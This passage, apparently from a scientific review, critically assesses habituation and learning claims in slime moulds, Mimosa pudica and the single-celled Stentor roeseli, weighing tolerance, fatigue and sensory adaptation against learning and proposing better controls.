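The avoidance weakened each day, steeply at first and then more slowly. By the sixth day, the trained cells' pseudopods were as large and as broad as those of controls on plain gel, although the quinine group still crossed somewhat more slowly and the caffeine group still hesitated longer. Controls that first met a repellent that day avoided it strongly, so five days of handling and bridge-crossing could not explain the change. Trained cells avoided the repellent they had not been trained on just as strongly. After two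 days on plain bridges, the quinine group avoided quinine as it had on day one. The caffeine group had regained only part of its avoidance and still touched a caffeine bridge sooner than it had at first.

Boisseau and colleagues conclude from the test with the other repellent that neither motor fatigue nor sensory adaptation explains the decline. Like the test with touch and light in *Stentor*, this one rules out fatigue but not a loss of sensitivity in one type of receptor. The researchers themselves infer that the change probably occurs in the primary sensors, and suggest that the cell makes fewer receptors for the repellent or that each receptor needs a stronger signal. A biologist would probably call that sensory adaptation in an animal. Wood found that habituation spreads across a *Stentor* cell. The bridge experiment produced no equivalent finding, but the next study came close to one.

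### Passing the response on by fusion

When two genetically identical plasmodia touch, they merge into one cell. *Direct transfer of learned behaviour via cell fusion in non-neural organisms* (Vogel and Dussutour, 2016) tests whether an untrained cell can acquire a trained cell's response through this fusion.

They first repeated the nine-day experiment with table salt at 150 millimolar, training 120 plasmodia on salty bridges and 120 on plain ones. Salt doubled the crossing time on day one. On day six the trained cells no longer showed an aversion to salt, while the untrained cells, exposed to it for the first time, crossed slowly. After two days on plain bridges, the two groups avoided salt equally.

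For the fusion experiment, the researchers prepared 2,190 trained and 2,190 untrained plasmodia and joined them in twos, threes and fours. The 19 arrangements covered every mixture from all untrained to all trained, with the trained cells at the edge or in the middle. An hour after first contact, they checked that the cells had fused and offered them a salty bridge scaled to their combined size. They scored each fused cell by comparing its crossing time with the average for fused cells that had no trained part. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 0.5 means the cell crossed in half the average time.

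Every mixture with at least one trained member crossed faster than mixtures with none. The score rose with the share of trained members up to about 40 per cent, then levelled off at 0.47. About 72 per cent of the time, the first pseudopod to cross the salt and reach the food came from the untrained part, which had never touched salt before.

To find out how long fusion had to last, Vogel and Dussutour joined another 500 plasmodia in pairs, separated them with a spatula after one or three hours, and tested each half alone. Pairs of two trained or two untrained cells served as controls. After one hour of fusion with a trained cell, the untrained partner avoided salt as much as any other untrained cell. After three hours, it avoided salt no more than its trained partner did. Veins between the two cells became visible after about two hours, which suggests that the response travels in the fluid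 flowing through them.

In *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of *Physarum* research, Reid (2023) objects to describing this as one individual acquiring a behaviour from another, because once the fluids have mixed there is only one cell, and its parts no longer correspond to the original two. The separation experiment does not fully answer this objection, since each half carries away a share of the mixture. It does show that whatever holds the memory can move through the cell and still work after the halves are separated. This would be true of either a signalling molecule or salt.

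### Salt as the memory

In *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019), from the same laboratory, tested whether the memory is the absorbed salt itself. They cut 20 large plasmodia in half and fed one half of each plain oat gel and the other salted oat gel for six days. The salt-fed halves then crossed a salty bridge as readily as a plain one. They contained about ten times as much sodium as the other halves, and the salt-fed halves with more sodium showed less aversion. Trained cells moved to ordinary food expelled most, but not all, of the sodium within three days.

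The team then tried to produce the effect without the six days of training. They placed a droplet of salt water on each of 80 small plasmodia and a droplet of distilled water on each of another 80, waited two hours for the cells to absorb it, and put half of each group on salty gel. In the published results, the cells given salt spread over the salty gel faster than controls did, but were just as slow to start. *Slime mould absorbs substances to memorise them* (2019), a summary by CNRS, the French research organisation that employs Dussutour, describes a stronger effect, with the cells given salt behaving like cells with six days of training.

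This experiment also leaves open how the salt worked. The droplet lay on the outside of the cell for two hours, so receptors in the membrane were exposed to salt while the cell absorbed it. The treatment may therefore have briefly trained the cell as well as putting salt inside it. Distilled water is an imperfect control because it differs from salt water in its osmotic effect as well as its sodium content. A droplet of another dissolved substance with the same osmotic strength would have helped to separate the effects of these two differences.

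Absorbed salt could explain how the response passes between fused cells. Vogel and Dussutour ruled out simple dilution because the response did not rise in proportion to the share of trained cells, but sodium can be diluted in proportion without its effect falling in proportion. If a trained cell holds ten times the normal sodium, a fused cell that is 40 per cent trained holds 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 times the normal amount. If that is enough for nearly the full effect, adding more trained cells will change the response little. The correlation between sodium and aversion among Boussard's trained cells counts somewhat against this explanation of the levelling off, although those cells were trained differently.

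### Memory after dormancy

When a plasmodium dries out slowly, it turns into a sclerotium, a hard dormant form that can revive when it gets wet. In the process it loses about half its protein and 65 per cent of its RNA, so a memory that depended on either would have to survive heavy losses. Boussard and colleagues trained plasmodia on salt, dried them, stored them for a month and revived them. Within 24 hours, 94 of 100 samples from trained cells had crossed a salty bridge, compared with 54 of 98 from untrained cells. Nearly all the samples in both groups crossed bridges without salt.

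The trained cells in that comparison had dried on paper soaked in salt water, which could have added to their sodium. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with paper soaked in plain water. The trained cells expelled some of their salt as they dried, but a month later they still explored salty gel more readily and contained more sodium than controls. Boussard and colleagues suggest that either a small amount of sodium is enough to preserve the response or sodium is not the only thing that preserves it. One reason for caution about the first explanation is that active cells also keep a little extra sodium at a stage when, in the earlier study, their aversion had fully returned.

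After dormancy, the untrained cells were less averse to salt than well-fed cells usually are. The researchers suspect that hunger was the reason, which would fit other experiments, reviewed by Reid, in which *Physarum* tolerates bright light to reach richer food.

In Quanta Magazine's *Slime Molds Remember*, Dussutour says that when cells were revived in salt after a year, untrained ones died, while trained ones survived and began to look for food. The neuroscientist John Smythies objected there that learning implies behaviour, and that dying is not behaviour. The later paper gives the numbers but leaves the data out of its analysis: 224 of 267 untrained cells died, while 149 of 288 trained cells survived. Smythies's objection is fair, since the difference in survival may reflect resistance to osmotic stress, as Boussard and colleagues also suggest. The objection does not apply to the one-month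 bridge test, in which only four of 400 samples failed to revive.

### Other laboratories

Not every experiment with salt has found that avoidance declines. In *Experience shapes future foraging decisions in a brainless organism*, Smith-Ferguson, Burnham and Beekman (2021) repeatedly exposed *Physarum* to light, salt and lavender in a set-up where taking the risk led to better food. According to Reid, cells repeatedly exposed to salt became more likely to avoid it, which looks like sensitisation. Smith-Ferguson and colleagues suggest that their result differed from earlier ones because more salt had built up in their cells, and because the earlier cells had received one prolonged exposure instead of repeated ones. The second explanation fits the cells that Boussard's team raised on salty food, but not Vogel and Dussutour's, which were exposed to salt once a day and still stopped avoiding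 it. The amount of salt is therefore the more promising explanation, but testing it would require an experiment that varies that amount.

The quinine result has held up better. Yoneoka and Takamatsu (2023), in *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium*, ran eight rounds of the bridge experiment in Tokyo with a weaker dose. Over four days, the cells on quinine bridges spread over a larger and larger area, as in the original study. Their speed rose significantly only when divided by the speed of control cells tested on the same day. That correction allows for differences between days, but the controls also slowed down over time, which would raise the ratio even if the quinine cells had not changed, so the increase in area is the more convincing replication.

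Yoneoka and Takamatsu also noticed that cells crossing plain bridges mostly formed tree-like networks of tubes, while cells that had crossed quinine several times formed meshes. On the fifth day the researchers cut the network of some cells in a Y shape and let it heal, and turned others by 90 or 180 degrees before the crossing. Both treatments made trained cells spread less and cross more slowly on quinine. Cutting made little difference to the controls on plain gel, so injury alone does not seem to explain the effect.

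If a cell's memory consisted only of absorbed quinine, turning the cell around should not weaken the memory, unless the quinine was unevenly spread. Yoneoka and Takamatsu therefore think that the chemical alters the network and the network helps to change the behaviour, but they could not show how. The meshes tended to form when a cell had broken its connection with the previous disc, so the network's shape may partly be a by-product of leaving the quinine behind.

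The newest study of the mechanism, *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* (Nishi, Tero and colleagues, 2026), fitted a model with seven adjustable values to the 2016 quinine data. The model cell moves forward at a speed proportional to the pressure at its rear minus the pressure at its front. Quinine raises the level of a chemical that increases pressure at the front, which slows the cell. Some of that chemical then spreads to the rear. Once the cell has left the bridge, the difference between the two pressures soon returns to normal, but both stay higher than before.

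The shared rise in pressure doesn't affect the cell's speed on plain gel, because speed depends only on the gap between the pressures. It does affect speed on the next quinine bridge. In the model, quinine also speeds up the breakdown of the chemical at the front, and more breaks down when there is more at the start. The front pressure therefore rises less, and the cell slows less. With the fitted values, any disturbance to the pressure gap halves in about an hour and a quarter, but the shared rise takes about 31 hours to halve. Daily crossings therefore build up a memory, and a few days without quinine erase most of it.

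The model matches the decline, the recovery and the steady speed on plain bridges. It works without any quinine remaining in the cell, so the 2016 results alone do not require absorbed quinine to act as a memory. But Nishi and colleagues did no new experiments, and they write that the real mechanisms have not been adequately explored.

### Learning or tolerance

In this dispute, tolerance means a substance affects the cell less than before. If the cell has learned, the substance affects it as before, but the cell responds differently.

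The case for tolerance is strongest for salt. Sodium slows *Physarum* by changing the voltage across its membrane, and Boussard and colleagues suggest that sodium inside the cell may restore that voltage. A trained cell would then cross faster because salt slows it less. The slow crossing on day one may not have been avoidance either, since a salty surface could slow a cell directly. *Drosophila* larvae, which have brains, can change in a similar way. Larvae raised on salty food start to avoid salt only at higher concentrations, and *Dietary Salt Levels Affect Salt Preference and Learning in Larval Drosophila* describes this as a kind of adaptation to the diet.

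A simple version of the tolerance account, in which the cell matches its surroundings, fits the measurements poorly. Boussard and colleagues compare the sodium in untrained cells with an earlier measurement of about 1.4 millimoles per kilogram. Ten times that is 14 millimoles per kilogram, still far below the 100 millimoles per litre in their test bridges. Absorbed sodium would relieve only a small part of the osmotic stress, so it probably acts in some other way or together with other changes in the cell.

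Habituation to caffeine is also harder to explain as tolerance. Cells new to caffeine crossed the bridge at normal speed once they had started, so the caffeine did not seem to hamper their movement. Training shortened the long wait before they started. Boussard and colleagues suggest that *Physarum* might absorb and store quinine and caffeine, as plants do, but their chemical measurements covered only sodium.

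Those who call the change learning usually define learning by what it does. *Habituation as optimal filtering* points out that habituation seems to have no single mechanism even among animals. On this view, salt can serve as a memory just as altered connections between neurons can. Reid told Quanta Magazine that *Physarum* learns under the classical definition of habituation, although its mechanism must be completely different from an animal's. The cognitive scientist Fred Keijzer compared the question of whether this is learning to whether Pluto is a planet, because the answer depends as much on the definition as on the evidence.

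Experiments could settle more than the comparison with Pluto suggests. The standard definition of habituation excludes a response that declines because the sensors or effectors have changed, and experiments can test whether salt has that effect on *Physarum*. On present evidence, tolerance explains much of the response to salt, while the response to quinine and caffeine could be tolerance or habituation. Crossing times alone cannot distinguish the two, which is a reason for caution about any marker of sentience that relies only on behaviour. The experiments also measured nothing that distinguishes fear from a chemical obstacle to movement, although CNRS describes the cells as learning "to no longer fear" a harmless substance.

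### The missing hallmarks

*Physarum* has clearly shown two of the ten hallmarks of habituation, a decline in response with repetition and spontaneous recovery. It has also shown stimulus specificity between quinine and caffeine. The month-long effect of salt may be long-term habituation, but only in cells that spent the month dormant. Boisseau and colleagues used one dose of each repellent, once a day, and claimed only the decline, the recovery and the specificity. The salt studies did not vary the dose or the timing of training either. Yoneoka and Takamatsu therefore overstate the evidence when they credit these earlier studies with seven hallmarks, including dishabituation and sensitivity to the frequency and intensity of the stimulus. None of the earlier studies retrained recovered cells to test for potentiation.

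The missing tests are the ones most likely to separate learning from tolerance. If tolerance is the whole explanation, the same total amount of absorbed salt should have the same effect whether the cell takes it up in a few long exposures or many short ones. A test of dishabituation would be more decisive. *Physarum* avoids light, so an experimenter could train cells on salt, expose them briefly to light, and test them on salt again while measuring their sodium. If the cells avoided salt again while their sodium level stayed the same, the absorbed salt could not be the whole memory.

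## The disputed habituation experiments on Mimosa

Slime moulds can absorb and retain the salt or quinine used in habituation experiments, but touching *Mimosa pudica* leaves no substance in the plant. The main rival explanation to habituation in Mimosa is fatigue. A folded leaf can take minutes to reopen, so a leaf that stops folding under repeated stimulation may have habituated, or it may not have recovered from the last fold.

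### How a leaf folds and what folding costs

Mimosa's leaves fold when the motor cells on one side of a pulvinus, the joint that moves the leaf, lose ions and water. According to *Mechanical Signaling in the Sensitive Plant Mimosa pudica L* (Hagihara and Toyota, 2020), a touch probably acts first on red sensor cells on the leaflet joints, and the change in their voltage spreads to the motor cells. Reopening the leaf takes energy because the motor cells have to pump the ions back in.

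Calcium seems to link the electrical signal to the movement. In *Calcium-mediated rapid movements defend against herbivorous insects in Mimosa pudica*, Hagihara, Mano and colleagues (2022) engineered plants that glow where calcium rises inside the cells. When they cut a leaflet, calcium rose in the joint up to 0.15 seconds before the leaflet moved, and a chemical that blocks calcium channels prevented both. After a touch, the calcium and electrical signals travelled together along the leaflet-bearing stem at 5 to 6 millimetres a second, slower than the few centimetres a second often quoted for Mimosa. The action potential stops at the joint where that stem begins, so a gentle touch folds only the leaflets on that stem. The slower signal from a wound can pass the joint and fold other leaves.

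The same team tested how folding benefits the plant. Gene-edited plants without pulvini lost 31 per cent of their leaf weight to grasshoppers, while ordinary plants lost 15 per cent. The grasshoppers also spent an average of 143 minutes on the immobile leaves, compared with 80 on the ordinary ones.

But a closed leaf catches less light, and its photosynthesis drops by up to 40 per cent, according to earlier measurements cited in *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower* (Gagliano, Renton and colleagues, 2014). *Applying Behavioral-Ecological Theory to Plant Defense* (Jensen, Dill and Cahill, 2011) describes a trade-off between the risk of predation and the energy a plant gains from light. Consistent with this trade-off, *State dependence, personality, and plants* (Simon, Hodson and Roitberg, 2016) found that leaflets were less likely to close after a disturbance if the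 light was dim or the plant was short of energy; neither effect requires learning.

### A century and a half of declining responses

Reports that Mimosa responds less to a repeated stimulus date back to the nineteenth century. *G. T. Fechner (1848)*, a 2026 paper on Gustav Fechner's case for plant sentience, cites one in Fechner's own book, and the botanist Wilhelm Pfeffer reported the effect from experiments in 1873. *Learning in Plants* describes a 1966 experiment in which Holmes and Yost let drops of water fall on a leaflet until it stopped closing, then touched it with a finger. The leaflet closed, which seems to rule out fatigue, but a finger may press harder than a drop of water.

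In 1972, Philip Applewhite tested habituation in leaflets detached from the plant and floated in water. The leaflets took longer to habituate when the gaps between stimuli were longer. He also looked for dishabituation, in which a different stimulus brings back the response to the original one, but did not find it.

### Dropping potted plants

Monica Gagliano, an ecologist then at the University of Western Australia, ran the best-known experiment with colleagues in Perth and Florence. They mounted a potted plant on a steel rail above a foam base, lifted the plant 15 centimetres and let it fall. A hollow in the foam stopped it from bouncing. A single fall closed all the leaves.

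Gagliano and colleagues trained 56 young plants, half kept in dim light and half in light about two and a half times as bright. They expected the plants in dim light to learn faster and remember longer, because closing their leaves needlessly would harm those plants more. They dropped each plant 420 times in one day, in seven trains of 60 drops, with either five or ten seconds between drops. The second train came ten minutes after the first, and the next four came at one, two, four and six hours. The seventh followed a shaking test.

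The researchers scored the response by measuring three leaves on each plant from tip to tip with callipers, before each train and immediately after it. They expressed the second width as a percentage of the first, so 100 per cent means the leaf was fully open when the train ended. Another 20 plants received only one drop, to give a baseline for an untrained response.

During the first train, leaves began to reopen after four to six drops, in less than a minute. As training went on, they were fully open by the end of each train and no longer closed at all. The closing response declined faster in dim light, where the leaves also reopened more fully.

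Immediately after the sixth train, the researchers shook each plant at 250 revolutions a minute for five seconds. The leaves closed as far as untrained leaves did after a single drop. Ten minutes later, once the leaves had reopened, the plants received their seventh train. By its end, the leaves were about as open as they had been after the sixth. Gagliano and colleagues conclude that neither fatigue nor sensory adaptation explains the decline, and that plants notice a harmless stimulus but "choose not to respond to it". Calliper measurements can't show whether a plant chooses, but the shaking test could in principle rule out fatigue.

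### Memory after six days and after a month

The researchers left the trained plants alone for six days and then gave them another series of 60 drops. Plants in dim light scored as high as they had at the end of training, while the score of those in bright light had fallen by 23 per cent.

These scores are not direct evidence that any habituation lasted six days. Even untrained leaves start to reopen within six drops, so a plant that had forgotten everything could habituate again long before the sixtieth drop. Gagliano and colleagues concede this, and add that during the retest some plants did not close fully when dropped and the others reopened after two or three drops. This is the study's most direct evidence of memory, but the paper reports it without counts.

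For the one-month test, the researchers moved 13 plants from dim to bright light and 13 from bright to dim. Five in each group were controls that received single drops, so the result for each group depends on about eight trained plants. After 28 days without disturbance, the trained plants repeated the full day of training.

In the plants that had moved to bright light, the first train left the leaves about as open as the last train had a month earlier (P = 0.16, where a difference normally requires a value below 0.05). Gagliano and colleagues interpret this as retention. But the leaves were also about as open as they had been after the very first train, when the plants had no training to remember (P = 0.51). Because the result did not differ significantly from either the trained or the untrained level, it does not show whether the plants had retained their training. With so few plants, the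 tests could easily have missed a real difference.

The plants that had moved to dim light scored higher than ever before. But dim light reduces closing even without training, and the plants were also a month older by then. The controls are of little help because they received only one drop, so nobody knows how open their leaves would have been after all 60 drops in the new light.

Gagliano and colleagues also argue that rapid relearning can be ruled out because the trained plants responded more uniformly after the month. The variation between them fell by 85 per cent in one group and 63 per cent in the other. But scores near 100 per cent have little room to vary, so the fall does not exclude relearning. The claim of a 28-day memory, which made the experiment famous, is therefore its least secure.

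### Biegler's objections and the reply

The psychologist Robert Biegler published a critique, *Insufficient evidence for habituation in Mimosa pudica*, online in 2017 and in print in 2018. Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski (2017) answered it in the same journal with *Plants learn and remember*.

Biegler objects, among other things, that the experiment left out several hallmarks of habituation and included tests that are not on the standard list. Gagliano and colleagues reply that they did not set out to test every hallmark, that the list is a guide rather than a set of requirements, and that older studies of Mimosa had covered several of the missing items. The first two points are reasonable, and few animal studies would meet a requirement to test every hallmark. The appeal to older studies is weaker, because in one of them Applewhite failed to find dishabituation, the hallmark most needed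 here. Varying the height of the fall would also have helped to distinguish habituation from fatigue.

Biegler's larger objection is that the plants may have been exhausted. The reply is that the leaves still closed when the experimenters shook them, which exhausted leaves could not have done. This rules out complete exhaustion, but a partly exhausted leaf might fail to respond to a weak stimulus and still respond to a strong one. The response to shaking therefore rules out partial exhaustion only if the shake was no stronger a stimulus than the drop.

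The shake could well have been a stronger stimulus than the drop, because it lasted for about 20 revolutions while each drop was a single jolt. Gagliano and colleagues chose the shake because it closed the leaves of untrained plants as effectively as a drop did, but two stimuli of different strengths can both close a leaf completely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drop has a strength of 2, a shake has a strength of 10, and a fresh leaf closes completely at anything above 1. If 360 drops raise that threshold to 5, a shake will still close the leaf but a drop won't, whether the threshold rose through tired motor cells, dulled sensors or learning.

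Other parts of the 2014 data are better evidence against exhaustion. The leaves had fully reopened, and reopening is the stage at which the cells have to pump ions. The later trains were also up to two hours apart, and an untrained leaf needs only 10 or 15 minutes to recover. According to the reply, Biegler accepts that fatigue does not easily explain all the results. However, energy-starved plants in Simon's study also kept their leaflets open more often, and in Gagliano's experiment the plants in dim light stopped closing their leaves soonest. Gagliano's team had predicted this because learning would be more valuable in dim light, but a shortage of energy could also explain it.

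The shaking test did not show dishabituation, although the 2014 paper calls it a dishabituation test. Leaves closed in response to the shake itself. When the drops resumed, the leaves were open again at the end of the train, so the shake had not visibly restored their response to drops. The paper presents this as a sign of how selective the habituation was. By the usual standard it would be a negative result, but the test was inconclusive because a response that returned for the first few drops would have disappeared before anyone measured the leaves.

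*Learning in Plants* says that, to rule out fatigue, the subject should respond to a second stimulus and then respond again to the original one. Charles Abramson, the psychologist who co-wrote that review, also co-wrote the reply to Biegler. The reply asserts that habituated plants "responded again to the vertical drop stimulus after the shaking stimulus", and uses this to exclude sensory adaptation. The 2014 measurements do not support this assertion, and the preceding sentence of the reply instead describes them as a return of the habituated response, which means that the leaves stayed open.

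Unless the shake restores the response to drops, sensory adaptation remains a possible explanation. The shake may have been stronger than the drops or acted on different sensors. Sensory adaptation also remained possible in habituated *Stentor* cells that still contracted in response to harder taps or light.

Gagliano and colleagues end by saying they are disappointed that Biegler offered no new data. More data would be welcome, but a critic can show that a control is inadequate without running a better one. Judging from the exchange, Biegler is right that the experiment does not establish habituation, but it does not establish fatigue either, as Gagliano and colleagues point out.

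### Experiments since the exchange

In 2016, *Learning in Plants* said that an independent laboratory critically needed to replicate the 2014 results. As of late 2026, no independent laboratory seems to have published an attempt to repeat the full protocol, successful or not.

The closest thing to a replication comes from Florence and shares a co-author, Stefano Mancuso, with the original study. Buti, Checcucci and colleagues (2025), in *The transcriptional mechanism behind Mimosa pudica leaf folding*, used the same dropping method on 24 plants. They left eight undisturbed, dropped eight once, and dropped eight repeatedly until their leaves stopped responding, which took about ten minutes. The decline in response therefore appeared again, but the researchers did not test whether another stimulus would still close the leaves or whether the effect lasted.

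Buti and colleagues looked for changes inside the leaf. One drop altered the activity of 789 gene transcripts, and repeated drops altered 4,907, many of them connected with stress. Photosynthesis also became less efficient in the light, and they suggest that a shortage of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, might limit both photosynthesis and folding. They call this speculative and did not measure ATP. The loss of efficiency also appeared after a single drop, so it does not by itself explain why the leaves stopped closing. The stress gene activity counts slightly against the learning account, since one might expect a plant that has learned to ignore a harmless drop to show less stress with repetition. But the team sampled whole leaves, and changes in the pulvini, where the folding happens, could differ.

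A preprint from Costa Rica, *Mechanisms and Plasticity in Leaves and Leaflets in a Creeping Legume* (2025), argues for exhaustion. The first touch to the joint at the base of the leaf stalk produced a large movement, the second a much smaller one, and later touches continued to produce small movements. The preprint attributes this to depleted energy and ion channels that are slow to reset. The pattern fits slow resetting better than a gradual loss of energy, which should have made each response weaker than the last. The finding may also have little bearing on training spread over a day, because a two-hour rest could give the joint time to reset.

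Other researchers have assumed that Mimosa habituates. *Mechanical Memory in Plants*, a 2024 physics conference abstract, takes it as known that repeatedly stimulated leaves close less and reopen faster, and treats the mechanism as an open question. *Memory and habituation to harmful and non-harmful stimuli in a field population* (2021) studied wild plants in Monteverde, Costa Rica. The researchers reasoned that if folding is a defence against herbivores, plants should not habituate to damage. Comparing the two kinds of stimuli helps distinguish learning from fatigue, since closing a leaf should be equally tiring whether the cause is a bite or a harmless knock. However, the comparison requires both stimuli to close the leaf equally far, and it is complicated by the additional signal that a wound sends through the plant.

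### A control that would settle it

The 2014 experiment needed a second stimulus no stronger than the first. *Long-term root electrotropism reveals habituation and hysteresis* describes such a test on plant roots. Roots in an electric field turn towards the negative electrode, but the response weakens after about three hours. After 17 hours, the researchers reversed the field without changing its strength. The roots turned towards the new negative electrode at once, so they had not become too tired to respond.

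Gravity makes it hard to reverse a fall, but an experimenter could match drops and shakes by reducing both until each closes fresh leaves only about halfway. Half the plants would then train on drops and half on shakes, with the same number of stimuli at the same intervals. Afterwards, each plant would receive one stimulus of the other kind while a camera recorded how far the leaves closed. The explanations predict different results:

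| Explanation | Trained on drops, tested with a shake | Trained on shakes, tested with a drop |
|---|---|---|
| General fatigue, stimuli equally strong | Weak closing | Weak closing |
| General fatigue, shake still stronger | Strong closing | Weak closing |
| Change specific to the trained stimulus | Strong closing | Strong closing |

Gagliano and colleagues ran only the first of these two tests, which cannot distinguish a specific change from an overly strong shake. Running both would distinguish them even if the matching were imperfect. Darkness also closes the leaves, but it would be a poor second stimulus. According to *Plant Movement Response to Environmental Mechanical Stimulation Toward Understanding Predator Defense*, the plant's daily opening and closing uses different groups of motor cells, which might still be able to respond when the others were fatigued.

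Strong closing in both tests would rule out fatigue but not the adaptation of separate sensors. To rule that out, the experimenter would train more plants on drops, shake half of them briefly, wait for all the leaves to reopen, and film the response to a single weak drop. If only the shaken plants closed their leaves, that would be dishabituation. The experimenter would also give untrained plants the same drop, with and without a shake beforehand, to check whether shaking makes any plant more responsive.

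A weak electrical pulse could help locate the change, because it can set off an action potential without using the touch sensors. If trained leaves closed as readily as untrained ones after the pulse, their motor cells would still be working. Researchers could also use the plants that Hagihara's team engineered to test whether a drop still raises calcium in the joints of a leaf that no longer moves.

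The claim about long-term memory needs a simpler control, a group of untrained plants of the same age kept in the same light for the month. Researchers would drop both groups on the same day and film them from the first drop. If the trained plants closed less at that drop, before either group could learn anything new, some effect of the original training would have lasted.

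## Escalating avoidance and trade-offs between needs

Habituation reduces an organism's response to a harmless stimulus. When a harmful stimulus continues, some single cells instead replace a mild reaction with stronger, more demanding ones. This can look like the behavior of an animal in growing discomfort, and some biologists call it decision-making.

In an escalating sequence of this kind, one stimulus produces several different reactions in turn. This differs from a fixed reflex, in which a stimulus produces the same movement every time, as when a hand pulls back from a hot stove. It also differs from a motivational trade-off, in which the reaction depends on what else the organism stands to gain or lose, as when someone carries a painfully hot dish to the table rather than dropping it and losing the dinner. Of the three, only the motivational trade-off is among the eight criteria of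 Birch and colleagues.

### Jennings and the failed replication

In 1902 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described how *Stentor roeseli*, a colourless relative of the *S. coeruleus* used in the tapping experiments, responded to repeated irritation. *S. roeseli* spends most of its time anchored to debris by a blob of mucus. Jennings used a pipette to direct carmine, a powdered red dye, at the cell's mouth. The cell first bent away. If the powder kept coming, the cell reversed the beat of its cilia, the hairs that normally sweep food inwards. Next it contracted, and finally it let go of the debris and swam off.

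Each step disrupts the cell more than the one before. Bending disrupts it little, but a contracted cell cannot feed, and a cell that detaches gives up its feeding site. Jennings noted that cells sometimes skipped steps or changed the order. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Make Decisions?* quotes his conclusion that the cell was "trying" different reactions "till one is found that affords relief".

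In 1967 Reynierse and Walsh published a failed replication that led many biologists to dismiss these observations. They treated the behaviour as possible conditioning and used a needle prod to signal that carmine was coming. They could not obtain *S. roeseli*, so they used *S. coeruleus*, which swims much more readily. Their cells soon swam off whenever carmine arrived, regardless of training. This was not a fair test of Jennings's claim, because a cell that leaves at once cannot show the steps that come before leaving. David Wood, whose experiments began the modern study of habituation in *Stentor*, still cited the study in 2009 as evidence that the sequence was not reproducible.

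### The 2019 replication

Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A complex hierarchy of avoidance behaviours in a single-cell eukaryote*, repeated the experiment on the right species. They used a fine glass needle to release pulses of tiny plastic beads beside the mouth of each anchored cell, and filmed 70 cells.

All 44 cells that detached had contracted first. The number of cells that showed both a contraction and a milder reaction (bending or a change in the cilia) also happened to be 44, and in 40 of these the milder reaction came first. If the order were random, both figures would be near 22. Dexter and colleagues counted bending and ciliary changes together because the two often happened at once.

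Few cells went through the full sequence. Of the 44 that detached, 14 showed neither bending nor a ciliary change beforehand. In the published list of sequences, 16 cells showed all four reactions at some point, but only three of those bent before the ciliary change, the order Jennings described. Trịnh, Wayland and Prabakaran, one of whom worked on the earlier study, found similar variety in 188 recordings. Their follow-up paper, *Behavioural analysis of single-cell aneural ciliate, Stentor roeseli, using machine learning approaches*, reports that many cells skipped steps and some contracted immediately, possibly because of the water pressure from the needle. In these recordings too, contraction always preceded detachment.

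The replication has several weaknesses, most of which Dexter and colleagues point out. Carmine, the irritant Jennings used, rarely worked, so they tried alumina, glass, sand and plastic beads. They settled on the plastic beads, in a suspension that contained 0.1 per cent sodium azide, a preservative that is poisonous to cells. Azide may have built up around a cell over several pulses, so the later, stronger reactions may have been responses to a higher dose rather than the result of a change in the cell. The paper does not report a trial with azide alone or with beads washed free of it, either of which would have helped to separate these explanations.

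The researchers also adapted the pulses to each cell, usually waiting until it seemed to be at rest before releasing more beads, which makes it hard to link a reaction to a particular pulse. They had not planned a control period, so they used whatever footage they had from before the first pulse, which ranged from nothing to about seven minutes. That footage already contained ten reactions, nine of which were bending or ciliary changes. Mild reactions therefore sometimes occur without any beads, while contractions rarely do, and this difference alone would tend to make the mild reactions come first.

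### A coin toss with missing cells

After each contraction, a cell either stretches out again or lets go. Dexter and colleagues found that the proportion of the 44 detaching cells still attached after *k* contractions fell roughly as e^(−0.689*k*). The chance of detaching after any one contraction is then 1 − e^(−0.689), or about 0.50, so about one in eight of these cells would still be attached after three contractions.

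A fair coin predicts that 22, 11 and 5.5 of the 44 cells will still be attached after one, two and three contractions. The published sequences fit this well, with 19, 10 and 7 still attached.

However, the calculation leaves out the 26 cells that did not detach during filming, so the fair coin describes only the cells that did, not *S. roeseli* in general. One of the 26 contracted 13 times in response to 13 pulses, and another contracted 20 times after a single pulse. When their contractions are included, only 44 of 174, or 25 per cent, led to detachment. The figure rises to 34 per cent if the count excludes the cell with 20 contractions as an outlier, and the last contraction of every other cell that stayed, since those cells might have let go after filming stopped.

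According to Scientific American, no known cellular mechanism can produce a fair coin toss, and nobody has replicated the finding. But the result is less mysterious if the true chance is somewhere between a quarter and a half and varies from cell to cell, because then there is no exact balance to explain. Two competing chemical processes with roughly similar rates would be enough to produce it.

### Whether the cell "changes its mind"

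Dexter and colleagues say that *S. roeseli* "changes its mind" because it responds differently to similar stimulation. They argue that the cells were not just following unnoticed cues from the experimenters, since in one recording a single pulse reached two cells and both contracted, but only one detached. This shows that the response depends on the state of the cell as well as the stimulus. The recording is weak evidence of a decision, because two cells can differ in many ways and the pulse may have reached them with different force.

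The biologist Scott Coyle, who was not involved in the study, told ScienceAlert that the phrase is anthropomorphic. Coyle suggests that the early reactions may change the cell's state, perhaps by altering which ion channels are available, making it more likely to contract or detach. On this view, the cell moves through a series of states and leaves each one at random.

Coyle's description fits the last step better than "changing its mind" does. In the model that Dexter and colleagues fitted, the cell has no memory of earlier contractions, so it is as likely to detach after the first as after the tenth. If the cell gave up on contracting because it kept failing, it should become more likely to detach with each contraction.

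The earlier steps show only slight signs of memory. In the published sequences, the first reaction was mild in 41 of 70 cells (59 per cent). If cells moved up a scale of reactions, a cell that had contracted should next contract again or detach, but cells returned to a mild reaction in 20 of 48 such cases (42 per cent). The fall in mild reactions is consistent with escalation, but a single cell supplied a quarter of the later cases, and the link between pulses and reactions is uncertain.

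John Staddon proposed a mechanism that would produce escalation without anything like a change of mind. As Trịnh and colleagues describe it, each reaction has a threshold, the concentration of irritant needed to trigger it, and more demanding reactions have higher thresholds. Performing a reaction raises its threshold, and when this passes the threshold of the next reaction, the cell switches. In an invented example, bending starts with a threshold of 1 and ciliary reversal with 2.5, and each bout of bending adds 1 to the bending threshold. In a strong irritant, the cell bends twice, which raises the bending threshold to 3, and then reverses its cilia because 3 is above 2.5.

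Trịnh and colleagues object that under this model every cell would go through every step in order, which is not what they saw. The model could still be right if the thresholds vary randomly, because a cell could then skip steps. Trịnh and colleagues also trained machine-learning models to predict which cells would leave. One of these, a decision tree, classified cells that spent a long time contracting as likely to stay. A cell that leaves early has less time to contract, so this result may not contradict escalation.

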